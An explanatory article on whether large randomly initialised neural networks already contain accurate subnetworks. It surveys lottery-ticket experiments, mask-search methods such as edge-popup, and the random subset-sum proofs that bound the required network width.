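# Do large random neural networks already contain small working circuits? Counting subnetworks at initialisation

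## The question, and what it means for a random network to contain a circuit

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers set the weights to random values, then train the network by adjusting them in small steps until its outputs become useful. Deleting some of the connections leaves a smaller network, and a large network contains an enormous number of these. Since 2018 researchers have asked whether one of these smaller networks may already do something useful, such as recognise a dog in a photograph, before any training. They have also worked out how large the random network has to be before this becomes likely.

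### Layers, weights and training

The simplest design arranges units called neurons in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. In most of the theory that function is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), σ(t) = max{t, 0}, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, write the whole network as a chain of such layers:

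G(x) = W_l σ(W_{l−1} ⋯ σ(W_1 x))

Here x is a list of d input numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and each W is a table of weights. The depth l is the number of these tables. The width n is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, meaning each layer between the input and the output. A network like this with one output has dn + n²(l−2) + n weights, which is 7,550 for 100 inputs, width 50 and depth 3. Some networks also add a constant, called the bias, to each neuron's sum.

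Random initialisation means drawing each weight independently from a fixed probability distribution. Malach and colleagues use the uniform distribution between −1 and 1. Many practitioners use a bell curve centred on zero, which they make narrower when the preceding layer is wider. The initial weights are unrelated to any task.

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope. In the notation of the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the update is p ← p − η∇f(p), where p stands for the weights, f for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Using every example at every step would take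 too much computation, so practitioners estimate the gradient from a small batch, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step depends only on the slopes at the current weights, with the whole network connected.

### Masks and approximation

Suppose we have trained a small network, the target network, to output a score near 1 if a photograph shows a dog and near 0 if it does not. The starting network is much larger, and its weights are random. The aim is to reproduce the target network's behaviour only by deleting parts of the starting network.

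Deleting a weight, or "pruning" it, means setting it to zero. A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight. A zero deletes the weight and a one leaves it unchanged, so a mask can remove weights but can't adjust the ones it keeps. If a neuron has the incoming weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, the mask (1, 0, 1) changes its sum from 0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.3x₃ to 0.8x₁ + 0.3x₃.

Random weights will almost never match the target's exactly, so the theory has to allow some error. Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026), in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, use the standard definition, in which a function h ε-approximates a function f on the ball of radius R if |h(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every input x whose length is at most R. The inputs have to be bounded because multiplying the input to a ReLU network without biases by ten multiplies its output by ten, so the gap between two such networks' outputs also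 grows tenfold.

This standard is demanding because it must hold for the worst input in the region, not just on average. If the target labels a photograph a dog whenever its score is above 0.5, a subnetwork within 0.01 of the target can disagree with it only about photographs that the target scores between 0.49 and 0.51. The subnetwork will also repeat nearly all of the target's mistakes. Experimenters usually report accuracy on test images instead, but two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree about many images.

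Over-parameterisation is the excess size of the starting network relative to the target, or "how much larger this random network has to be" (*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, 2020). It matters whether the excess is measured in width or in number of weights, because the number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of the width. A network ten times as wide can have a hundred times as many weights.

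### Four senses of "contain"

The claim that a random network contains a dog detector is ambiguous, and people disagree about it partly because they mean different things by "contain".

Read literally, the claim is that a single neuron in the network, with every connection in place, gives a high output for photographs of dogs and a low one for everything else. *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls it implausible that a random network has a neuron that detects dogs reliably. It considers the claim more plausible for very small circuits, such as one that responds to an edge in an image.

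A looser reading allows a weighted sum of existing neurons. Perhaps no neuron tracks dogs, but the outputs of a thousand neurons, added up with suitable coefficients, do. For a network with one hidden layer the sum has the form

f(x) = Σ uᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)

where wᵢ holds the random incoming weights of neuron i, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ is its weighted sum of the inputs, and one may choose the coefficients uᵢ freely. Researchers call this model random features. The detector is present only as a set of ingredients, and someone still has to find the coefficients. With a squared-error loss that is fairly easy, because the output depends on them linearly and finding the best ones comes down to solving a system of linear equations.

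One can also keep the coefficients fixed and only remove whole neurons. This gives a neuron-subnetwork, Σ uᵢbᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), where each bᵢ is 0 or 1 and the uᵢ are the network's initial random output weights. Ferré and colleagues point out that this is strictly more restrictive than random features. A neuron that would help if its coefficient were 2 can only be used with the random coefficient it started with.

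The most permissive kind of deletion removes individual weights and leaves a weight-subnetwork. This can change what the remaining neurons compute. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.9 on a signal for floppy ears and a weight of −1.3 on a signal for grass. When the input is a dog on a lawn, both signals are 1, so the neuron computes 0.9 − 1.3 = −0.4, which ReLU turns into zero. If the grass weight is deleted, the same neuron outputs 0.9 and acts as an ear detector. Removing whole neurons cannot produce this change, because it keeps both weights or loses both. Changing the coefficient on the neuron's output cannot produce it either, because any multiple of zero is zero.

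So a starting network may contain a dog detector as a weight-subnetwork even if none of its neurons responds to dogs, because the weights that the mask would delete still feed other signals into the subnetwork's neurons. The LessWrong post therefore does not count such a subnetwork as a pre-existing dog detector, and argues that pruning itself performs much of the optimisation. A commenter on the post agreed that "contains" can mean "contains under pruning", but asked why the detector must be a single neuron when a weighted sum might serve training just as well.

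### Two counts that pull against each other

The first reason for doubt is the number of possible circuits. If each weight of the target can take one of ten values, there are 10^N ways to fill in a target with N weights, or 10^100 for a target with only 100 weights. Many of these settings compute nearly the same function, but the number of different functions still grows exponentially with N. A network with a billion neurons at initialisation offers only a billion functions if we count one per neuron, a tiny number by comparison. The LessWrong post makes roughly this argument. Its author grants that a dog detector is much more special than a random circuit, but argues that there are still exponentially many functions that special, so no network will ever be big enough.

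But the number of masks grows exponentially with the number of weights. Each weight is either kept or deleted, so M weights allow 2^M masks.

| Weights in the starting network (M) | Possible masks (2^M) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 1,000 | about 1.1 × 10^301 |

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) used a small image classifier for handwritten digits with about 266,000 weights. Even this network has roughly 10^80,000 possible masks. Deleting whole neurons gives far fewer options. A network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 50 neurons and one output has 5,050 weights, so it has about 10^1520 masks on its weights, but only 2^50 (about 10^15) ways to choose which hidden neurons to keep.

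The commenter who questioned the single-neuron standard had earlier replied to the post that the many subgraphs of a slightly larger network balance the many possible circuits. A starting network needs 333 weights to have at least as many masks as there are targets with 100 ten-valued weights, since 2^333 is a little more than 10^100. If each target weight can take a thousand values instead of ten, the number of targets rises to 10^300, and the starting network needs 997 weights. The required number of weights grows with the logarithm of the number of targets, so a modest excess of weights might suffice.

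Both counts are correct, but they apply to different senses of "contain". The first is evidence against finding the detector in a neuron of the intact network, and the second is evidence for finding it in a subnetwork that keeps only some of the weights.

A large number of masks does not by itself prove that one of them selects a good subnetwork. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) gives an informal argument for why an extremely wide network should contain one. Let q be the tiny but nonzero probability that a given subnetwork has weights close enough to those of a good network. With S subnetworks, the chance that all of them miss is effectively (1 − q)^S, which shrinks towards zero as S grows. If q is 10^−30, that chance is 37% with 10^30 subnetworks and less than one in 10^43 with 10^32.

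The formula's weakness is that it treats the subnetworks as independent draws, although they share weights. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) object to the same assumption in explanations of training. An extreme case shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose 1,000 parallel connections run between the same two neurons, each with weight 0.5. There are 2^1000 masks, but only 1,001 possible total weights. Random weights avoid these repeated sums, but a proof still has to show that their sums fall close to every value one might need.

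### Two hypotheses and a conjecture

Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a random network contains a sparse subnetwork (one that keeps only a small share of the weights) which, trained alone from its original random values, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most as many training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket and found examples in pruning experiments. A winning ticket for recognising dogs still has to be trained before it can detect them. The forum post *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes the ticket as untrained, but with some property that makes it efficient to train.

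In the same paper, Frankle and Carbin separately suggested the lottery ticket conjecture, which they labelled untested. They proposed that when SGD trains the full network, it finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subsets. Martinelli and colleagues collected more than 30 passages from papers, lectures and websites that use the lottery image in this way, some of which present the conjecture as an established result. The experiments on winning tickets don't establish it, because they show only that a subnetwork can learn when trained alone, not what happens to the same weights when the rest of the network trains alongside them.

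The strong lottery ticket hypothesis, conjectured by Ramanujan and colleagues, is that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that is already accurate without any training. Malach and colleagues gave the first proof, for weight-subnetworks. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) states that, with high probability, a random network with m weights can be pruned to ε-approximate any target network that has O(m/log₂(1/ε)) weights, where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". For ε = 0.001 the logarithm is about 10, so the target may have about a tenth as many weights as the random network, up to that constant. The word "strong" can mislead, because the hypothesis doesn't cover what gradient descent does.

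In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) regard the existence of these untrained subnetworks as settled and finding them as the hard part. They have in mind algorithms that search for a mask, whereas ordinary training adjusts all the weights at once and deletes none. The dog detector therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the circuit is there, in which sense, and in how large a starting network. The second is whether training can reach it if it is there.

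## 2018 to 2019: experiments that found working subnetworks without training weights

Long before 2018, engineers knew that they could train a network, delete most of its weights (sometimes more than 90%) and lose almost no accuracy. Training the small network from the start would take less computation, but when they gave a pruned network new random weights and trained it again, it usually ended up less accurate than the original. Frankle and Carbin instead tried resetting the remaining weights to their initial random values before retraining.

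### Train, delete, rewind, retrain

Their procedure draws random weights, stores a copy and trains the full network. It then deletes a fixed share of the weights in each layer, choosing those closest to zero after training. Next it resets each surviving weight to its stored value, a step called rewinding, and trains the remaining subnetwork with the deleted weights held at zero. The procedure can run once or in rounds that each delete 20% of the remaining weights. Using rounds takes more computation but finds smaller winning tickets. Seven rounds leave about 21% of the weights, and fifteen leave about 3.5%.

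Frankle and Carbin trained their digit classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They measured learning speed by the training step at which the loss on held-out images was lowest. The subnetwork reached that step 38% earlier than the full network when 21% of its weights were left. With 13.5% left, its test accuracy was 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and the advantage disappeared only when 3.6% were left. They also tested three convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The best winning tickets improved test accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points and learned up to 3.5 times as fast.

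A further experiment kept the mask but drew new random weights, to test whether the initial values mattered or only the pattern of connections. With 21% of the digit network's weights left, the subnetwork with its original values learned 2.51 times as fast as the redrawn one and was half a percentage point more accurate. The pattern also mattered, because two of the convolutional networks kept or improved their accuracy with new weights when pruning was moderate.

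All these accuracies come after retraining. Frankle and Carbin did not measure how well a subnetwork classifies right after rewinding, so their experiment gives no evidence about performance with untrained weights. In later experiments on larger networks, rewinding all the way to the initial weights failed.

### Testing the subnetwork before retraining

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) made the missing measurement in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*. They had reason to expect a result better than chance, because weights that finish near zero are often weights that training has been shrinking. If a weight starts at 0.3 and ends at 0.02, deleting it sets it to 0, which is much closer to its trained value than 0.3 was, so the mask partly reproduces the effect of training. As a check, they held the deleted weights at their initial values instead of at zero, and the retrained networks did worse,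 except perhaps at very heavy pruning. When they zeroed only the deleted weights that had moved towards zero and held the rest at their initial values, the networks did at least as well as Frankle and Carbin's.

An untrained digit classifier gets about 10% of images right, as expected by chance with ten digits. A mask that kept the weights that were largest after training raised the same untrained network's accuracy to nearly 40%, while a random mask left it at chance. Zhou and colleagues then used a mask that favoured weights that were large after training and had not changed sign, and accuracy reached about 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. When they also replaced each kept weight with a constant of the same sign, accuracy reached 86% and 41%. They called a mask that lifts an untrained network above chance a supermask.

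These masks still came from a trained copy of the network, so choosing them had already used information about the digits. Next, Zhou and colleagues learned the mask directly. Each weight stays at its random value and gets an adjustable number m, which a formula converts into a probability. On every pass through the network, the weight is kept with that probability, and SGD adjusts the m's to lower the loss. This method reached 95.3% test accuracy on MNIST and up to 65.4% on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on four networks, each at the level of pruning that worked best.

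| Network | Mask from trained weights | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier (MNIST) | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| 2 convolutional layers (CIFAR-10) | 22.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| 4 convolutional layers (CIFAR-10) | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| 6 convolutional layers (CIFAR-10) | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

Rescaling multiplies a layer's weights by the ratio of the total number of weights to the number kept, to make up for the missing signal. In a ReLU network without biases, this factor can't change which class gets the highest score, so it can help only by making the search for a subnetwork easier.

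### How edge-popup finds a mask

Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that the coin tosses held this method back. In a large network, two passes almost never use the same subnetwork, even with fixed probabilities, so the gradient estimates are noisy. Their algorithm, edge-popup, removes the chance element. It gives a score s to every weight, keeps the weights at their random values and trains only the scores:

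1. Rank the weights in each layer by score. Keep the top k per cent and delete the rest.
2. Run a batch of labelled images through the resulting subnetwork and compute the loss.
3. Update every score, including the scores of deleted weights.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new scores.

For a connection from neuron u to neuron v, the update in step 3 is

s_uv ← s_uv − α (∂L/∂I_v) Z_u w_uv

where α is the learning rate, L the loss, I_v the weighted sum entering neuron v, Z_u the output of neuron u and w_uv the connection's random weight.

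A tiny change in a score usually leaves the ranking as it was, so the mask and the loss don't change either. The true gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent could not use it to improve the scores. Edge-popup instead uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if each mask entry were the score itself rather than a zero or a one. Deleted connections also get a gradient this way, so they can return to the subnetwork.

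Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to neuron v's input is −0.5, so a larger input would lower the loss. Two connections lead to v from neurons that both output 1. Connection A has weight 0.8 and score 0.50, and is currently deleted. Connection B has weight −0.4 and score 0.53, and is in use. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's score rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04 to 0.54, while B's falls by 0.02 to 0.51. If the mask can include only one of them, A now replaces B, and the input to v rises by 1.2, in the direction that lowers the loss.

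Ramanujan and colleagues prove that when their search swaps connections within one layer and leaves the rest of the subnetwork unchanged, the loss on the current batch falls, provided the loss is smooth enough for its slope to predict the effect of the swap. The theorem covers only one step on one batch, so it does not guarantee that the search ends at a good mask. Finding the best mask is computationally hard in the worst case.

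Edge-popup never changes a weight, but it is still gradient-based optimisation on labelled data. It makes 100 passes over the training images and adjusts a score for each weight, so the labels determine which parts of the random network stay. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) searches without gradients by varying and selecting candidate masks, but any such search still needs examples of the task to tell a good mask from a bad one.

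### The match with a trained network on ImageNet

Ramanujan and colleagues' best-known result is on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a random Wide ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network with 69 million weights, and used edge-popup to select 30% of them. The subnetwork, with 20.6 million weights, classified 73.3% of the test photographs correctly. A trained ResNet-34, a smaller network of the same family with 21.8 million weights, had the same accuracy.

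The match depends on drawing random weights that all have the same size within a layer and differ only in sign. With weights drawn from the usual normal distribution, the same procedure reached 67.95%. A Wide ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way reached 78.1%, so the masked network remained well below the trained version of the same network. The best classifiers scored far higher even in 2019, but these figures are still useful for comparing choosing weights with training them.

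ResNets use batch normalisation, which may also confound the results. It re-centres and rescales the signals inside the network using averages over the images. Edge-popup freezes its adjustable parameters, but the averages still depend on the data. Christopherson and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their convolutional test so that a high score before training could not come from adapted averages.

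Ramanujan and colleagues tested whether a subnetwork that already works is a better starting point for training by training the weights of the subnetworks they had found. One from ResNet-50 reached 73.6% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for a randomly chosen subnetwork of the same size. They concluded that good performance at initialisation doesn't explain Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets.

### Later search methods

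Later researchers kept the frozen random weights and changed the search method. *Slot Machines* (2021) offers each connection K random values and learns which one to use. A digit classifier with Frankle and Carbin's layer sizes reached 97.0% on MNIST with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight. With eight values, a six-layer convolutional network beat its trained counterpart on CIFAR-10. One can think of this method as deleting connections from a larger network, which has K parallel connections in place of each original one, using a mask that must keep exactly one of each K.

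Others tried to avoid the straight-through estimator. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, explain that its gradients are biased, because they are not the gradients of the actual loss, and that some weights may never get a chance to enter the mask. One can instead let mask entries take values between 0 and 1 during the search, so that exact gradients exist, and round them at the end. Arora and Teuscher do this to find subnetworks to train later, starting from briefly trained weights. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) applies a method without gradient estimators to frozen random weights. On CIFAR-10, using a network with six convolutional layers, the method reached 75% accuracy with a quarter of the weights or fewer. A coin-toss method like that of Zhou and colleagues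 found no competitive masks once it had to delete more than half of the weights.

Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, take the same route. They multiply each random weight by a gate

z = max(0, min(1, μ + noise))

where μ is a learned number and the noise comes afresh each time from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5. A gate with μ = 0.5, the starting value, is at least partly open 84% of the time. At μ = −0.5 it is open 16% of the time, so a gate that has nearly shut can still recover. The loss includes a penalty on the expected number of open gates, which pushes the search towards sparse masks. At the end the method drops the noise and keeps a weight if its μ is above zero.

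On CIFAR-10, Tsayag and Lindenbaum report 83.1% accuracy for a random ResNet-50 with 91.5% of its weights deleted, and 88% for a Wide ResNet-50 with 90.5% deleted. They also tested image transformers. Swin-T reached 80% with half its weights deleted, compared with 87.26% after ordinary training, and ViT-base reached 76% with 90% deleted.

These masks would be much sparser than those edge-popup usually finds, but the evidence is weak. Tsayag and Lindenbaum report no repeated runs or error bars. They claim nearly twice the sparsity of edge-popup at equal accuracy, citing an 88% score for edge-popup on Wide ResNet-50 with half the weights deleted. They attribute that score to Ramanujan and colleagues, whose paper reports results for Wide ResNet-50 on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Tsayag and Lindenbaum reach 96% and compare this with an edge-popup variant at 85%, although Zhou and colleagues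 had reached 95.3% in 2019 on a network with the same layer sizes.

Their claims to be first also need qualifying. The 2025 work on CIFAR-10 had already learned masks without gradient estimators. They also describe their transformer results as the first of their kind, but *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) cites a 2021 paper on what is hidden in a one-layer randomly weighted transformer.

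Christopherson and colleagues address a different weakness. Edge-popup needs a value of k for every layer, and nobody knows the right values in advance. Even a network with 950 weights in three tables allows more than 18 million combinations of these values. Christopherson and colleagues tried many settings on a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, which sorted pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset into ten classes. Edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%, depending on the setting.

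Double-scoring gives each layer twice as many scores as it has weights. The extra scores are dummies that belong to no weight. The method ranks all the scores together and keeps the top half, so a layer with four weights keeps four of its eight scores. If three of those are dummies, one real weight survives. The layer can keep anywhere from zero to four real weights, and the search determines how many. The dummy scores get no gradient, so they stay fixed while the search adjusts the real weights' scores.

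When set to delete 90% of the weights, double-scoring reached 80.1% in the same test, with a standard deviation below 0.2 points over three random initialisations. For such sparse masks, the user still has to replace "the top half" with a smaller share, but only has to choose one number for the whole network.

The gain in accuracy is less clear. In the main comparison, with 90% deletion requested, double-scoring reached 82.7% accuracy and edge-popup reached 77.7%, but double-scoring had deleted only 81.3% of the weights. When both had deleted 90%, double-scoring reached 78.0% and edge-popup 77.7%. This near-tie is unsurprising, because double-scoring reached 90% deletion only when 95% was requested. That setting keeps 5% of a doubled list of scores, which is enough for 10% of the real weights. The mask kept 10% of the real weights, so almost none of the kept scores belonged to dummies and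 the method was close to plain edge-popup.

On CIFAR-10, with a convolutional network and equal sparsity, double-scoring reached 46.7% accuracy against edge-popup's 46.2% in one comparison and 45.7% against 49.1% in another. Its advantage is producing a usable mask without a long search over settings. Christopherson and colleagues don't claim that it beats a well-tuned edge-popup everywhere.

### What a successful search can establish

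Finding a mask that reaches a given accuracy proves that the particular random network contains a subnetwork with that accuracy. Such masks are rare. In the clothing test, random masks scored between 9% and 12%, about chance, while a mask that edge-popup found by deleting half the weights reached 84.0%, close to the fully trained network's 84.5%. Matching a trained network's accuracy is a weaker result than ε-approximation.

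These experiments also give some support to the idea that larger networks offer more subnetworks to choose from. Ramanujan and colleagues widened a six-layer convolutional network while keeping half its weights, and when it was wide enough, the untrained subnetwork matched the trained network on CIFAR-10. In a four-layer network, widening helped even when they lowered k, the percentage of weights kept, to hold the number of kept weights constant, so the gain did not come only from having a larger subnetwork. The best values of k were between 30 and 70, a range centred on 50, where the number of possible masks is greatest.

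But a network narrower than those in which edge-popup succeeds on CIFAR-10 might still have a good mask that the search misses. The spread from 18.6% to 84.4% shows how easily this can happen. Trying every mask would settle the matter, but this is possible only in tiny networks. Christopherson and colleagues did so for a network with eight hidden neurons that had to reproduce a sine curve. Edge-popup could match the best mask there, but its results varied greatly with the share of weights it kept in each layer. For larger networks, experiments cannot show whether a good subnetwork is absent or the search failed to find it. Establishing how large a random network must be for any given target and any error ε requires a proof, and the first proofs appeared in 2020.

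## 2020: from polynomial to logarithmic width

In February 2020, Malach and colleagues proved that a large enough random network contains a weight-subnetwork that ε-approximates any target network of a given size, provided the target's weights are not too large. The width they required grew polynomially with 1/ε and was too large for any computer to store. Later that year, two other groups reduced this growth to logarithmic. All three proofs first approximate a single target weight using random weights, then repeat the construction for every weight in every layer. They differ mainly in how many random weights they use to approximate each target weight.

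### One random path for each weight

Suppose an output neuron in the target has a weight of 0.4 on an input x. A mask can't adjust a random weight to this value, so Malach and colleagues insert a layer of random neurons between the input and the output neuron. A path through one of these intermediate neurons, with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, contributes bσ(ax) to the output neuron. When ax is positive, this equals abx, so the path acts like a connection of weight ab.

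When ax is negative, ReLU turns it into zero and the path contributes nothing. A single path can therefore serve inputs of only one sign. The proof gets around this with the identity t = σ(t) − σ(−t), which writes any number as its positive part minus its negative part. A target neuron with d inputs becomes

σ(Σ wᵢxᵢ) = σ(Σ σ(wᵢxᵢ) − Σ σ(−wᵢxᵢ))

Each inner term on the right involves only one input, so a single path can approximate it. For the weight 0.4, the proof requires one path with incoming weight near 0.4 and outgoing weight near 1, and another with incoming weight near −0.4 and outgoing weight near −1. If x = 1, the first path contributes about 0.4 and the second contributes 0. If x = −1, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes about −0.4. Together, the two paths approximate 0.4x for both positive and negative x.

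The mask keeps these two paths and deletes all other connections of their intermediate neurons. Each target weight therefore requires four surviving weights, two incoming and two outgoing. The remaining subnetwork is nearly as small as the target, even though the starting network is far larger.

The imitations have to be precise because their errors add up. A neuron with d inputs has 2d inner terms, so each path's weight product should lie within ε/(2d) of the weight it imitates. With 500 inputs and ε = 0.01, the margin is 0.00001. The chance that a random path falls within the margin is proportional to ε/d, so a pool of many more than d/ε paths will very probably contain one that does. In this example, d/ε is 50,000.

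This argument follows the paper's sketch. The full proof needs more neurons because it requires the outgoing weight to be close to 1 or −1 and the incoming weight to be close to its own target, although only their product matters. These conditions are independent and each holds with probability about ε, so both hold with probability about ε². The pool for one weight therefore grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The formal lemma requires about 212,000 intermediate neurons to imitate a single weight with an error of at most 0.02 and a 99% chance of success.

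To imitate a whole layer, Malach and colleagues repeat the construction for each of its neurons, then stack the imitated layers. Each target layer needs its own intermediate layer, so a target with l layers needs a random network with 2l layers. For a two-layer target, a three-layer random network is enough, because the proof can match the final layer's weights directly.

If the input and all the target's layers have width d, the formal theorem requires a width of about d⁵l²/ε², leaving out a constant and a logarithm. Errors accumulate over the inputs to a neuron, the neurons in a layer and the target's l layers, so each imitated weight must be accurate to about ε/(d^1.5 l) to keep the final error below ε. Each weight has its own pool of intermediate neurons, and the size of the pool is the inverse square of this accuracy, d³l²/ε². A layer has d² weights, so the total width is d² times the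 size of one pool.

### Keeping several paths instead of one

The mask keeps one path from a pool of 50,000 and discards the rest. But the output neuron sums its inputs, so the mask could instead keep several paths whose products add up to the target weight. This leads to the random subset sum problem. Given n random numbers and a target z, how large must n be before some subset sums to within ε of z?

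With ε = 0.01, a target of 0.1 and numbers drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, a single number is a hit if it lies between 0.09 and 0.11. That range is a hundredth of the interval, so the chance of a hit is 0.01 and a hit takes 100 draws on average. The chance of no hit in 100 draws is still 37%, and reducing it to 1% takes about 460 draws.

Subsets are far more plentiful than numbers. With n numbers there are 2^n subsets, and we can estimate how many of them have a sum near the target. In a randomly chosen subset, each number is present half the time. A uniform number between −1 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, so it contributes 1/6 to the variance of the sum. The sums then roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance n/6, whose height at the centre is 1/√(2πn/6). Multiplying this height by the width of the target range, 2ε, and by the number of subsets gives

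expected hits ≈ 2^n × 2ε / √(2πn/6)

| Random numbers (n) | Subsets | Expected hits for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.3 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 86 |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | about 8,900 |

Subset sums of seven random numbers can approximate a target roughly as well as the best of a hundred single numbers. Each additional number almost doubles the expected number of subset sums within ε of the target, so halving ε requires about one more number, whereas the single-number method would need twice as many draws.

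### From an average to a guarantee

An average of one hit does not mean that a hit is likely. Subsets overlap, so their sums rise and fall together. If one of the numbers is 0.001, including it or leaving it out hardly changes a sum, so hits come in pairs. An average of one could then mean two hits half the time and none the other half. There is also a 1 in 128 chance that seven random numbers are all positive, in which case no subset comes close to a target of −0.1.

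The network theorem also has to cover every target weight between −1 and 1 using the same random numbers. This interval contains 100 separate ranges of width 0.02. Even if hits were independent, a range with an average of 0.95 hits would be empty 39% of the time. With an average of 8,900 hits, independence would make an empty range practically impossible, but the hits are not independent, so this still needs a proof.

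George Lueker supplied one in 1998, long before anyone applied it to neural networks. He had earlier worked with Narendra Karmarkar, Richard Karp and Andrew Odlyzko on a closely related problem, how evenly n random numbers can be split into two groups. In *Probabilistic analysis of optimum partitioning* (1986), they found that for a large class of distributions, the median of the smallest possible difference between the two sums is exponentially small in n.

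Lueker's 1998 theorem concerns n independent numbers drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. There is a constant C such that, for any ε below 1/3, if n is at least C log(1/ε), then with probability at least 1 − ε, every target between −1 and 1 is within ε of the sum of some subset of the numbers.

Lueker tracked the share of the interval from −1 to 1 that lies within ε of at least one subset sum. Unlike a count of hits, this share includes each target only once, however many subsets reach it. He revealed the random numbers one at a time and measured how much the share grew at each step. To control the randomness, he restricted the argument to certain kinds of subsets and transformed the share into a form he could analyse with martingales, which are random processes whose expected next value equals their present value.

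Da Cunha, D'Amore and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Random Subset Sum Problem*, found a simpler proof that follows the share directly. Suppose the first t numbers cover some part of the interval. When the next number X arrives, one can leave it out, which keeps everything already covered, or add it to any earlier subset, which covers a copy of the old region shifted by X. The new region is the union of the two. If v is the covered share before the step, its expected value afterwards is at least

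v × (1 + (1 − v)/4)

The factor 1 − v accounts for overlap, because the shifted copy adds less when less is left to cover. While v is small, each number increases the covered share by almost a quarter on average. Once the covered share passes one half, each number reduces the uncovered share by at least an eighth on average.

For ε = 0.01, the covered share starts at 1%, since the empty subset covers the targets between −0.01 and 0.01. If the share grew at this guaranteed average rate, it would pass 50% after 20 numbers and 99.5% after 40. The uncovered gaps would then have a total length of less than 0.01, so every target would be within 0.01 of a covered one and therefore within 0.02 of a subset sum.

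The actual growth is random, and each step depends on all the earlier ones. Da Cunha and colleagues consider this dependence the main difficulty. They show that while less than half the interval is covered, each new number has at least a 1 in 15 chance of increasing the covered share by at least a sixteenth of its current value, whatever happened before. The wait for such an increase is therefore no longer than the wait for a success in independent trials with a 1 in 15 chance. About 65 increases take the share from 1% to 50%, and the number needed grows with log(1/ε). A similar bound covers the second half.

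This caution makes the constant in the bound large. For ε = 0.01, the bound gives no guarantee until n exceeds 1,950, which is more than the 460 numbers that suffice to hit one target with a single draw. For ε = 0.000001, the bound applies above 6,510 numbers, whereas hitting one target with a single draw takes about 4.6 million. The theorem therefore establishes the rate of growth, but the expected counts better indicate how many numbers are needed in practice.

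### From subset sums to a network

Ankit Pensia, Shashank Rajput and colleagues applied Lueker's theorem to random networks in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*. Like Malach and colleagues, they start with one target weight w and a layer of 2n random intermediate neurons between the input and the output, but n only has to be of order log(1/ε). We can assume w is positive, since the negative case works the same way.

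1. Divide the intermediate neurons into two groups of n.
2. In one group, delete every neuron whose incoming weight a is negative. The remaining neurons respond only to positive inputs, and each contributes abx, where b is its outgoing weight.
3. Choose a subset of these neurons whose products ab add up to nearly w. For positive x, their combined output is nearly wx.
4. In the other group, delete every neuron whose incoming weight is positive. The remaining neurons respond only to negative inputs, and each again contributes its weight product times x.
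5. Choose a subset of this group whose products also add up to nearly w.

Suppose w is 0.5 and three neurons in the positive group have incoming weights 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and outgoing weights 0.7, −0.4 and 0.2. Their products are 0.63, −0.24 and 0.10, which sum to 0.49. None of the three neurons would approximate w acceptably on its own.

The products of two uniform numbers cluster near zero, with density ½ log(1/|z|) at z, rather than being uniformly distributed. About half the neurons in each group also drop out because they have the wrong sign. Both complications make the constant C larger but leave the logarithmic dependence unchanged, because Lueker's result extends to any distribution that contains a uniform part, meaning that with some fixed probability the number comes from a uniform distribution on an interval around zero.

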